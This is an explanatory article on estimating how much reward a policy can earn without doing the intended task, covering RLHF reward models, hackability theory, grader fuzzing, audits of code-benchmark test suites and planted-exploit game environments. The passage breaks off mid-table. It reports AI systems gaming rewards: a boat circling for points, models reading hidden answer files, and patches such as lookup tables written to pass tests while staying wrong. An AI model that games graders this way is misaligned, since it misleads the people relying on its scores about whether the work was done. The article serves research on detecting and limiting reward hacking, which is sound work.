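# Estimating the maximum reward a policy can obtain without performing the intended task

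## What is being estimated, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning scores an AI system's outputs with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The designers want the reward to track how well the system did some task. Often it does so only roughly, and an output can score high without doing the task at all. Researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a racing game in which the boat spun in circles picking up power-ups instead of following the track. The maximum reward that a system can obtain without performing the intended task is the score of the best exploit that the scoring rule leaves open.

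The policy is the system being trained, a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs. The grader turns an output into a score, called the proxy reward. It can be a short program that checks an answer, a suite of software tests, a neural network, or a general language model prompted to judge. The true reward is the score that a perfect judge of the intended task would give the output. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization, which researchers approximate with independently written tests or expert review, both of which have errors.

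The grader behind most chatbots is the hardest to analyse. Conversation has no natural score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds one from human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings, a network of 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the fine-tuned model to increase that number. It also penalised the model's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is a measure of how far its output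 distribution had moved from that of the fine-tuned model it started as. This last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so every judgment of quality came from the reward model.

That network is an imperfect stand-in. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model is at best correlated with how useful the chatbot turns out to be. Known exploits range from wordy, confident answers to strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

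### The ceiling

For a given input, the failing set contains every output that does not perform the intended task, under some stated definition. Take the highest proxy reward in the failing set, do the same for every input, and average:

$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{y \in F(x)} \hat{r}(x,y)\Big]$$

where $x$ is an input, $F(x)$ its failing set and $\hat{r}(x,y)$ the proxy reward of output $y$. This is the highest average score open to a policy whose outputs all fail. A policy may randomise among failing outputs, but its average on an input is then a weighted average of their scores, and a weighted average never exceeds the largest score in it. A policy that always gives the top-scoring failing output reaches the maximum exactly. Training does not enter into it.

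"Ceiling" is a working name, since the literature has no settled term. The nearest formal equivalent is a quantity in Wahi, the largest amount by which any policy's average proxy reward exceeds its average true reward, within a class of policies. Wahi describes this quantity as a measure of capacity, not a claim about what an optimizer will find, and the same is true of the ceiling. But different exploits can determine the two quantities. An output with proxy reward 0.92 and true reward 0.40 has a gap of 0.52, while one with proxy reward 0.60 and true reward zero has a gap of 0.60. If both count as failing, the first sets the ceiling even though the second has the larger gap.

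The maximum reward a policy can obtain without performing the intended task depends on the grader, the policies allowed and the definition of failure. Changing any of these can change the maximum substantially.

Naming the grader takes care because "the reward model trained on this dataset" describes a family of graders, each with its own ceiling. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, but when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 candidate responses, they chose differently more than half the time.

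The formula above lets the policy choose a different output for each input. The ceiling can be lower if the policy must give the same reply to every prompt. Suppose there are two prompts and two stock replies, and each reply scores 1 on a different prompt and 0 on the other. A policy that can choose a reply for each prompt averages 1, while a policy that must give the same reply to both averages 0.5. Limits on length, or on distance from the reference policy, also reduce the options. Wahi proves that enlarging a class of policies can never lower its worst-case gap, because every policy in the smaller class is also in the larger one. For the same reason, enlarging the class can never lower the ceiling.

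Some policies bypass the grader's judgment entirely. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) distinguish reward gaming, where the system exploits a reward function that scores some behaviour wrongly, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Their example of tampering is Super Mario World, where a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, set its own score. If the allowed policies include this kind of tampering, the maximum reward is the largest number the memory register can hold, and estimating it is a software security problem.

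The narrowest definition of failure covers only outputs that don't attempt the task, such as an empty reply, an off-topic reply, or a single word. A wider definition includes wrong answers, and a still wider one includes every output whose true reward is at or below some threshold. As the set of failing outputs grows, the ceiling either rises or stays the same. It also becomes harder to determine which outputs belong in the set, because a blank reply is easy to recognize, but identifying a wrong answer requires an answer key, and applying a threshold requires a judge of true reward.

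There is also no default threshold for failure, and a ceiling published without its failing set is hard to use. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), uses the reference policy as the threshold. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the reference policy. This tests a policy's average reward, so applying it to individual outputs requires a further decision. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Di Langosco and colleagues, in their account of systems that learn the wrong goal, formally define goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward.

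### The exploit margin

The exploit margin is the ceiling (the maximum reward a policy can obtain without performing the intended task) minus the score of honest work on the same inputs. A policy gets more reward by exploiting than by doing honest work when this margin is positive, so even a high ceiling is harmless if honest work scores higher.

Wahi supplies an example small enough to solve by hand, with one input, five possible outputs and two alternative graders.

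| Output | Probability under the starting policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If every output with a true reward of 0.4 or less counts as failing, the failing set is a, d and e. With c representing honest work, proxy A has a ceiling of 1.00, set by e, and a margin of 0.20. Proxy B has a ceiling of 0.90, set by a, and a margin of only 0.05. If the failing set is narrowed to a alone, treated as a blank reply, proxy A's ceiling falls to zero and its margin to −0.80. Proxy B's ceiling and margin stay the same because the blank reply is the output it overrates.

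"Honest work" also has to be defined. Output c is the best honest answer available, but the starting policy produces b more often, and its honest outputs average about 0.57 under proxy A. The best exploit's margin over that average is 0.43, more than double its margin over c. Comparing the best exploit with a typical honest answer therefore overstates the exploit's advantage, though it may describe fairly well what a mediocre policy could gain.

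### Why a raw reward-model score means nothing alone

Proxies A and B share a scale with the true reward, from 0 to 1. A reward model has no such scale, and the reason lies in how it learns. The usual statistical account of preference labels is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

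$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it scores higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable.

Now add a constant $C(x)$, which may differ from prompt to prompt, to the score of every response to $x$. The difference becomes

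$$\big[r(x,y_1) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The constant $C(x)$ cancels, so the model's predicted preferences and its fit to the data stay the same, and no number of comparisons can determine $C(x)$. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that the same cancellation holds for rankings of more than two responses. Because $C(x)$ can differ between prompts, a reply that scores 7 may be the worst candidate for its prompt, while a reply that scores −2 may be the best for another.

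A raw ceiling averaged over prompts includes the average of the arbitrary constants $C(x)$. The margin does not, provided that the honest answer and the exploit respond to the same prompt, because subtracting one reward from the other cancels $C(x)$. The margin is also the quantity that matters for training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy under RLHF's penalised objective, so $C(x)$ does not affect which behaviour that objective favours.

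Some practitioners fix the offset more thoroughly than others. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average. This is a precedent for measuring against honest work, but a single shift for the whole model leaves the differences between prompts in place. Eisenstein and colleagues had to go further because they wanted to use the median or minimum of several reward models' scores, and neither is meaningful if the models have different offsets. They added a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. This fixes the offset for each prompt, but zero is then the midpoint of a pair's scores rather than the score of an honest answer.

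Subtracting one reward from another gives a margin that is still in the reward model's own units. Wahi warns against comparing proxy gaps across unrelated benchmarks without calibration, and margins from two reward models call for the same caution. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 2 can be read as a prediction that people would choose the exploit over the honest answer 88% of the time, but this prediction is unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive, that one number determines them and that annotators' quirks play no part, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The best-scoring exploit is also often unlike any output the labelers compared, so the 88% would be the reward model's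 extrapolation and not evidence about people.

### A score found, a limit proved, a tendency estimated

A complete table of outputs would show the ceiling, but for a real reward model that table would need a row for every possible reply. Researchers therefore settle for a lower bound found by search, a certified upper bound, or a statistical estimate, and these are easy to confuse.

Suppose a researcher who cannot see the table draws 100 outputs from the starting policy and scores the failing ones with proxy A. The draws have a 97% chance of including output d. Output e appears once in 200 draws on average, so 61% of such searches miss it. A typical search therefore finds a maximum of 0.92, and the researcher can claim that the ceiling is at least 0.92, which is a lower bound by search. The bound is valid if the output really does fail the task, but a search that finds no high-scoring failing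 output does not show that the ceiling is low.

A certified upper bound is a number that the score provably cannot exceed on a stated set of inputs. Proxy A has a maximum of 1, so 1 is a valid bound, and in this case it is exact. The same bound is 0.10 too high for proxy B. A reward model often has no built-in maximum, so the bound must be proved another way, such as by limiting the grader's error. If the proxy reward never exceeds the true reward by more than $\varepsilon$, and failing outputs have true reward of at most $\tau$, then no failing output scores above $\tau + \varepsilon$. In the example, $\tau$ is 0.4 and the largest error is 0.9, which gives a bound of 1.3. This is correct but useless on a scale that ends at 1. Wahi notes that establishing any such limit on error for a real evaluator is a separate empirical problem.

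A statistical estimate describes the score a process tends to reach. If the researcher repeats the 100-draw search many times, the best failing score averages 0.94, but this average is not an upper bound. The process of most interest is training. As a stand-in for it, Wahi computes the policy that maximises proxy A minus a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. As the penalty weakens, true reward climbs to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. At the weakest penalty in the calculation, the average proxy reward is 0.92, and c still makes up about a fifth of the outputs. The ceiling is 1.00 at every penalty strength. The calculation does not model how a neural network learns, so this gap between the likely score and the possible one is only illustrative.

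For search, Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, as a security red team would. For proof, they proposed formal verification, which by 2018 had been applied to networks with over a million parameters. They added that a proof against a learned specification is only as useful as the specification is accurate. Likewise, a certified ceiling is only as useful as its failing set is accurate.

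### Some exploit is almost always available

Estimating this maximum would be unnecessary if designers could write proxies that no policy can exploit. Skalse and colleagues, who studied when this is possible, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy has higher expected proxy reward than another but lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

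Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy must be deterministic, but hackable if the robot can randomise. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing earns 0.6 on both the proxy and true reward. It scores higher on the proxy than a policy that always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0 on the proxy, but lower on true reward, where the kitchen policy earns 1.

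The general theorem covers finite environments. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or they rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both. The argument is short when policies may depend on the whole history. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both, and choosing randomly between these two, with adjustable odds, can achieve any value in between. For any third policy, some odds match its value on the first reward, and some odds match its value on the second. If these odds differ, odds halfway between them give a higher value than the third policy on one reward and a lower value on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the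 odds are always the same for both rewards, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that has volume in policy space, so it still holds when we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy or nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this small condition, which was missing from the original statement. Language models sample their outputs and training shifts the probabilities gradually, which looks much more like the first case, though whether a particular network can represent a set of policies with volume is a separate question.

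The result does not show that hacking will occur, or how much reward it would gain. The paper calls its own definition "arguably too strict", since a reversal of any size counts, even one between two perfectly good policies, and it says that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* adds that knowing a pair is hackable does not establish whether the trained policy will be beneficial or harmful. Proxy A, for example, is hackable because d outscores the better output c. If the designer counts only the blank reply a as a failure, the margin is −0.80 and failing gains nothing. If d and e also count as failures, the margin is 0.20 in the exploit's favour. The proxy is hackable in both cases, so the designer needs the margin to tell them apart.

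## Rule-based graders and test suites, where the ceiling can be computed or counted

In a small environment with known rules, a designer can compute the ceiling exactly. The designer deletes every action that can complete the task, then finds the policy that earns the most reward with the remaining actions. That policy cannot complete the task, so its reward is the ceiling.

In an example boat race, one pickup sits near the start. It gives a reward of 1 and reappears every three steps, so a boat that circles it collects 1 at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on. Finishing the race takes five steps, gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. A reward $t$ steps away is discounted to $0.9^t$ of its face value.

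With the finish deleted, the boat can do nothing better than circle for ever. After three steps it is back where it started, so the value $V$ of circling is one pickup now plus the same value three steps later:

$$V = 1 + 0.9^3\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{1}{1-0.729} = 3.69$$

The ceiling is 3.69, which the boat reaches by circling. Ignoring the pickup and heading straight for the finish yields $5 \times 0.9^5 = 2.95$, so the exploit margin is 0.74. Finishing becomes the better strategy only if the bonus is raised above $3.69 / 0.9^5 = 6.25$. This threshold depends heavily on the discount. At 0.99 per step, circling yields 33.7 and the bonus has to exceed 35.4. With no discount, the reward from circling grows with the length of the episode and exceeds any fixed bonus if the episode is long enough.

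Deleting the actions that complete the task is harder when actions have random outcomes. Even an action that completes the task one time in ten must be deleted, and this can leave a state with no actions. The designer must then delete that state and every action that might lead to it, and repeat until nothing more needs deleting. Otherwise the calculation includes policies that sometimes complete the task by accident.

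The racing boat that Skalse and colleagues mention comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI says that finishing the course normally cannot earn as much, so the exploit margin was positive. The agent's score is only a lower bound on the ceiling, because OpenAI trained an agent rather than computing the maximum possible score.

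DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to the form of the reward. The CoastRunners targets gave a shaping reward, which is extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward is the change in a score assigned to the boat's situation, so the rewards over a full circle add up to zero, ignoring discounting, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave reward on every lap.

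### The general form is a linear programme

Deletion counts a boat as having done the task if it circles a hundred times and then finishes, although it earns almost exactly as much as a boat that never finishes. A designer who considers that a failure, or whose task can be half done, needs a threshold on true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that any good definition of reward hacking should specify one. Given a threshold, standard software can compute the ceiling exactly by solving a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints.

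The conversion relies on describing a policy by its visit frequencies, as Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) do in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $q(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the policy takes $a$ in $s$, with later visits discounted. The policy's total return is the sum, over all states and actions, of $q(s,a)$ times the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, so return is linear in $q$ for both the proxy reward and the true reward.

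Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, state the programme for an agent that must earn as much as possible while keeping some cost, such as fuel or risk, within a budget. They take it from a 1999 treatment by Altman. Putting the proxy reward $\hat r$ in the objective, and the true reward $r$ in place of the cost, turns it into a calculation of the ceiling:

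$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q}\quad & \sum_{s,a} \hat r(s,a)\,q(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,q(s,a) \le \tau \\
& \sum_{a} q(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,q(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s \\
& q(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s, a
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint excludes every policy whose true return exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The second ensures that the frequencies are physically possible by requiring visits to a state to equal the probability $\mu(s)$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $P$ gives the probability of each move. Without this constraint, the programme would assign unlimited visits to the action with the highest reward, whether or not any policy could reach it. The last constraint forbids negative visits, which the programme could otherwise use to cancel out true reward.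 The policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $q(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state. In states that the policy never visits, the choice of action doesn't matter.

Suppose the finishing bonus in the boat race is 10, so that finishing at once gives a return of 5.90 and circling gives 3.69. Let the true reward be 1 for finishing, so that finishing at once has a true return of 0.59. With $\tau = 0$, the programme rules out finishing and returns 3.69, the same as deletion. With $\tau$ at half of 0.59, the best policy can finish at once half the time and circle otherwise, for an average of 4.80, but part of that average comes from finishing the race as intended. A threshold on average true return is therefore a looser constraint than the ceiling's, which requires every output to fail.

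The half-and-half policy is typical of constrained problems. Without the threshold, the achievable frequencies form a flat-faced solid whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. The threshold cuts through the solid and creates new corners that are mixtures of deterministic policies. With a single threshold, the best policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

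A proxy can go wrong abruptly because a small change in reward can move the optimum from one corner to a distant one, as raising the bonus past 6.25 does. Karwowski and colleagues drew random pairs of true and proxy rewards in grid worlds and other small environments, then optimised the proxy with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage is weak evidence of how often designed proxies fail this way, because the rewards were random.

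The programme has one variable for each state-action pair, so the designer must be able to enumerate the pairs and must know the transition probabilities and the true reward for each. Jiang and Ye show how to proceed when these are unknown but an experimenter can sample any pair. Their bound on the number of samples, in the version without constraints, grows with the fourth power of the number of states. A language model writing 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible replies, which is too many to enumerate. A designer who had the true reward for every pair could also train on it directly instead of using a proxy. The calculation is therefore mainly useful for test environments, where researchers already know the right answer and want to know what a flawed grader would reward.

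### With pass/fail graders, count the tasks

Many graders for mathematics and code give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and this makes the ceiling a count. For each task, the best failing output scores 1 if the grader passes any wrong answer at all, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over tasks gives

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{share of tasks on which at least one wrong answer passes}$$

The ceiling is different from the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass. A grader that rejects 99.9% of wrong answers still has a ceiling of 1 if the remaining 0.1% includes at least one answer for each task.

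A right answer that passes scores 1, the same as a successful exploit, so exploits raise a policy's score only on tasks it cannot solve or where the grader wrongly rejects good work. Suppose a policy can solve 60 of 100 tasks, and wrong answers can pass on 30. If it can already solve all 30, exploits add nothing to its score, but if it can solve none of them, it can reach 90. The ceiling is 0.30 in both cases, so estimating how much a particular policy could gain from exploits also requires knowing which tasks it can already solve.

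### Fuzzing graders for mathematics, tool calls and code

Programmers look for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to graders before any training. Ray deliberately put ordinary programming mistakes into graders for arithmetic problems, JSON tool calls and short Python functions. A mathematics grader takes the first number anywhere in the reply as the answer, a JSON grader checks that the required fields exist but ignores their values, and a code grader passes a program that prints the expected text without computing it. Ray ran each buggy grader and a strict counterpart on the same generated replies over ten random seeds.

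The buggy graders passed 83% of the wrong mathematics replies, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders passed none. Ray then tested whether two simple learning methods would find the bugs from reward alone. One kept the reply templates that scored well and mutated them. The other was a minimal form of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable probability weight per template. Both reached an average reward of 0.97 on mathematics, where the strict grader accepted only 15% to 17% of the final replies, and 1.00 on tool calls, where the strict grader accepted 15% to 18%. The gap between reward and strict correctness disappeared when the strict graders supplied the reward. Finding a first exploit never took more than four queries to the grader, and two were enough in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics and 98 of 100 on tool calls.

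Ray planted the bugs and supplied a pool of templates that contained the exploits, so the high scores partly reflect this design. They show that reward feedback concentrates a policy's choices on an exploit when one is easy to find. Ray says the scores are not an estimate of how often a trained neural network would find one.

The evidence from existing software is thinner. Ray replayed 60 wrong answers through math-verify, an open-source checker, which passed 10 of them. All ten gave the correct value in the prose but lacked the final-answer marker that Ray's strict grader requires. A model that writes the right number has arguably solved the problem, so these count as failures only if the task includes the format. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy passed none of the 60 and accepted all 40 right answers, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 replies, against 90 for math-verify.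 A third tool, jsonschema, passed none of 80 bad tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch a well-formed call with the wrong contents.

Ray also repaired the buggy graders one check at a time. After the mathematics grader began requiring a final-answer marker, 28 of 120 wrong replies passed, down from 100. The JSON grader needed five added checks, and after four, 62 of 500 wrong calls still passed. The ceiling can fall much more slowly than these counts. If the final check blocks a pattern that works on every task, the ceiling stays at 1 until that check is added.

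### Attacking the test suites of real software projects

Real test suites have unintended holes, and the only practical way to count them is to try to exploit them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports in open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests and with the gold patch, the fix that the project adopted. Rajan had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that would pass the tests while changing what the code does, then applied each patch in the task's own container and ran the project's tests. In the first round, a patch passed on 9 of 49 tasks. In two further rounds, Rajan gave the model the logs of its failed attempts, and patches passed on five more tasks.

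That made 14 of 49 tasks, which the first version of the paper printed as 28.5%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites this figure, but Rajan has since replaced it. The original audit relied on the attacker's own report that its patches were wrong. Rajan then compared the patches with the gold patch on additional inputs and found that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only correct fixes, even though the model had been asked for wrong ones. The current figure is 11 of 49, or 22.4%, and it depends heavily on the attacker and on the test used to decide whether a patch is wrong.

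| Attacker | What counts as a wrong patch | Share of the 49 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Attacker's own claim (first version) | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Behaves differently from the gold patch on some input | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A reader also labelled it a hack | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Behaves differently on an input that the bug report states | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, gold patch withheld | Behaves differently on some input | 32.0% |
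| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown 30 lines of the gold patch, one run | Behaves differently on some input | 57.1% |
| The same, counting success in any of three runs | Behaves differently on some input | 71% |

The 22.4% also comes from only 49 tasks, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 13% to 36%. All of the tasks come from two projects, astropy and Django.

Rajan concludes that a correlation between an audit's flags and models' pass rates cannot validate the audit on its own, and that the exploits themselves have to be run. Rajan's first version had offered such a correlation as additional support. Across 134 models, pass rates were 14 points higher on the flagged tasks than on others of similar difficulty, as one would expect if models were benefiting from weak tests. But flags placed at random produce a gap that large 8% of the time. Most of the 29-point gap for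 the stronger attacker's flags reflects how easy the tasks are to pass by any means.

The same applies to repairs. Rajan used a language model to write new tests that would block the known exploits, and a language-model judge to assess whether each test would work. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's 92 positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the new test rejected the gold patch, and in the other 16 it let the exploit through. Even when Rajan removed tests that the gold patch failed before passing the rest to the judge, 16 of 42 verdicts were wrong. Without that filter, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Relying on the judge would have put the ceiling on those eight tasks at one in eight, when it was still at least seven in eight.

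The current version extends the attack to benchmarks released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got wrong answers past the graders on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE 1.1, 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 from Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. One passing patch was a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. In these audits, a hack counted only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Models made the final judgment that an answer was wrong, without human labelling. Another 35 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 had passing patches that the checks could not classify, so the count for that benchmark could be as high as 58.

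### An audit finds only what its attacker finds

These shares are lower bounds on the ceiling, found by search, provided the patches are wrong. The true ceiling is probably much higher. For almost any fixed set of tests on a function, there must be a wrong program that passes by storing the right outputs for the tested inputs and returning nonsense for all others. For SWE-bench Pro V2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote such a program, a query rewriter that was a table of the 16 tested queries. If the policy may output any program, the ceiling is therefore close to 1 for nearly every test suite that leaves some inputs untested. It is more useful to measure how many tasks a given attacker can beat with given information and effort, as an audit does, though the result means little without a description of the attacker.

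Different methods also find different holes. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where programs check scientific outputs such as fitted parameters, Rajan gave a coding agent up to an hour per task to find an exploit, and it failed on all 61 tasks that it finished. Rajan then tested graders without an attacker, by corrupting the reference solution's outputs in known ways, such as scaling them or replacing values with blanks, and submitting the results. Five of 40 graders passed outputs that were clearly wrong. One gave full marks to a table whose key column contained no numbers, because the grader checked only the row count and the minimum of another value. The coding agent had attempted four of these five tasks and missed the hole in each.

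What an attacker can achieve also differs from what models do when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the five leading models on DeepSWE 1.1 and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong, although 8% of the benchmark's tasks were hackable. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan's rule for confirming an error is much stricter, so it is unclear how much of the gap is real.

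### A wrong patch may still contain most of the work

In a pass/fail count, a patch that does nothing and a patch that misses one edge case are equal failures. In Open-SWE-Traces, a public collection of coding attempts for training models, Rajan checked 384 attempts that had earned the reward and judged nine wrong. Seven of the nine were partial fixes or fixes that broke something else. One of these seven corrected most of a random sampler, but the sampler still returned items in their original order on the example in the bug report. The other two attempts did not address the bug report at all, but earned full reward because the tests covered only unrelated changes the project had made at the same time.

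Only those two fit the ordinary meaning of "reward without performing the task". A designer worried about policies that learn to do nothing would count two, while one worried about shipping broken software would count nine. The narrowest definition gives a ceiling of zero on SWE-bench Verified, because every task includes tests that fail on the unpatched code, so an empty patch cannot pass.

Some programs that a test suite marks wrong are correct. Zhang trained a small model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and collected 2,821 programs that passed those tests but failed a larger set of about a hundred. Zhang could verify a real bug in 47.6% of them, with an interval of 36% to 60% after accounting for the clustering of programs by task. A ceiling counted from disagreement between two test suites would therefore include many programs with no verified error.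 Even so, a check of this kind before training predicted where wrong code would earn reward.

These errors matter more in training than an equal amount of random noise. If a grader flips its verdicts at random, the effect averages out over many attempts, but a gap in a test suite rewards the same wrong program every time the policy produces it.

### Planting an exploit whose payoff is known

Researchers can avoid the search by building the exploit themselves. Wahi describes a simple case in which a test item has a deliberately inappropriate reference answer. A system that does the task honestly should fail this item, so a pass suggests it has seen the hidden answers. The exploit margin on such an item is 1 by design. A pass can also come from coincidence or a bug elsewhere in the evaluation, and Wahi treats it as a reason to investigate.

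*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) builds whole environments this way. Its Hack-Verifiable TextArena consists of 21 text games, with a simulated file system added for the player to explore. Some single-player games hide the solution in a file, and others expose source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the player may find a file with the opponent's instructions, or one whose contents go into the opponent's prompt every turn. Software tracks every action and flags each exploit by a fixed rule, so no human or language model has to judge whether hacking took place.

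In a game such as Wordle, where players guess a hidden word, a model that reads the answer from the file and submits it wins. No unplanned exploit can score more than a win, so the ceiling is the value of a win. Across the games with a hidden solution, the 12 models that Roth and colleagues tested won an average of 61% of the games they played without hacking. If a win counts as 1, the exploit is worth about 0.39 more than honest play. The real margin may be larger, because models hacked more on harder games, so the games without hacking were probably easier. The gain from hacking is much less certain in the two-player games, because knowing an opponent's instructions does not guarantee a win.

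The models did not collect most of this reward. On average, they read the hidden solution in 13% of three-game runs and exploited the source-code bug in 35%. The rate of reading the hidden file ranged from zero for GPT-5.4 to 56% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These file-reading rates include runs in which the model did not use the answer. In separate tests on three puzzles, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the hacking rate, but not to zero, and most models hacked more often as the puzzles became harder. When a model can already win honestly, reading the hidden file does not raise its score.

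## Every one-token reply scored by ten reward models

Researchers can find a reward model's exact maximum if the list of allowed replies is short enough to score in full, as it is when replies are limited to a single token. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, with about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3 models and about 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 models. A reward model built on one of these has the same vocabulary, so each prompt has that many possible one-token replies.

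In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produced about 1.8 million scores across the ten models. The models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Nine ranked in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The largest had 27 billion. Six derive from Llama models and four from Gemma. Most of the replies were ones no person would give, because the models' vocabularies include words in many languages, blank space, fragments of code and control tokens, such as the marker that ends a text.

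Scoring every one-token reply ensures that the highest-scoring failure among them is not missed. Sampling replies from a language model would quickly find the obvious answers, but it would rarely answer this question with a piece of code, which might be the highest-scoring failure.

### What scored highest and lowest

All ten models gave their highest score to a sensible answer. "LOVE" came first for seven models, and "LIFE", "Love" and "freedom" each came first for one. The winning word was in capitals for eight models, although capitals do not make it a better answer.

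The scores below come from two models by the same developer. Some words appear twice because the vocabulary includes them both with and without a leading space.

| Rank | GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LOVE | 4.594 | freedom | 3.359 |
| 2 | LOVE | 4.562 | Freedom | 3.266 |
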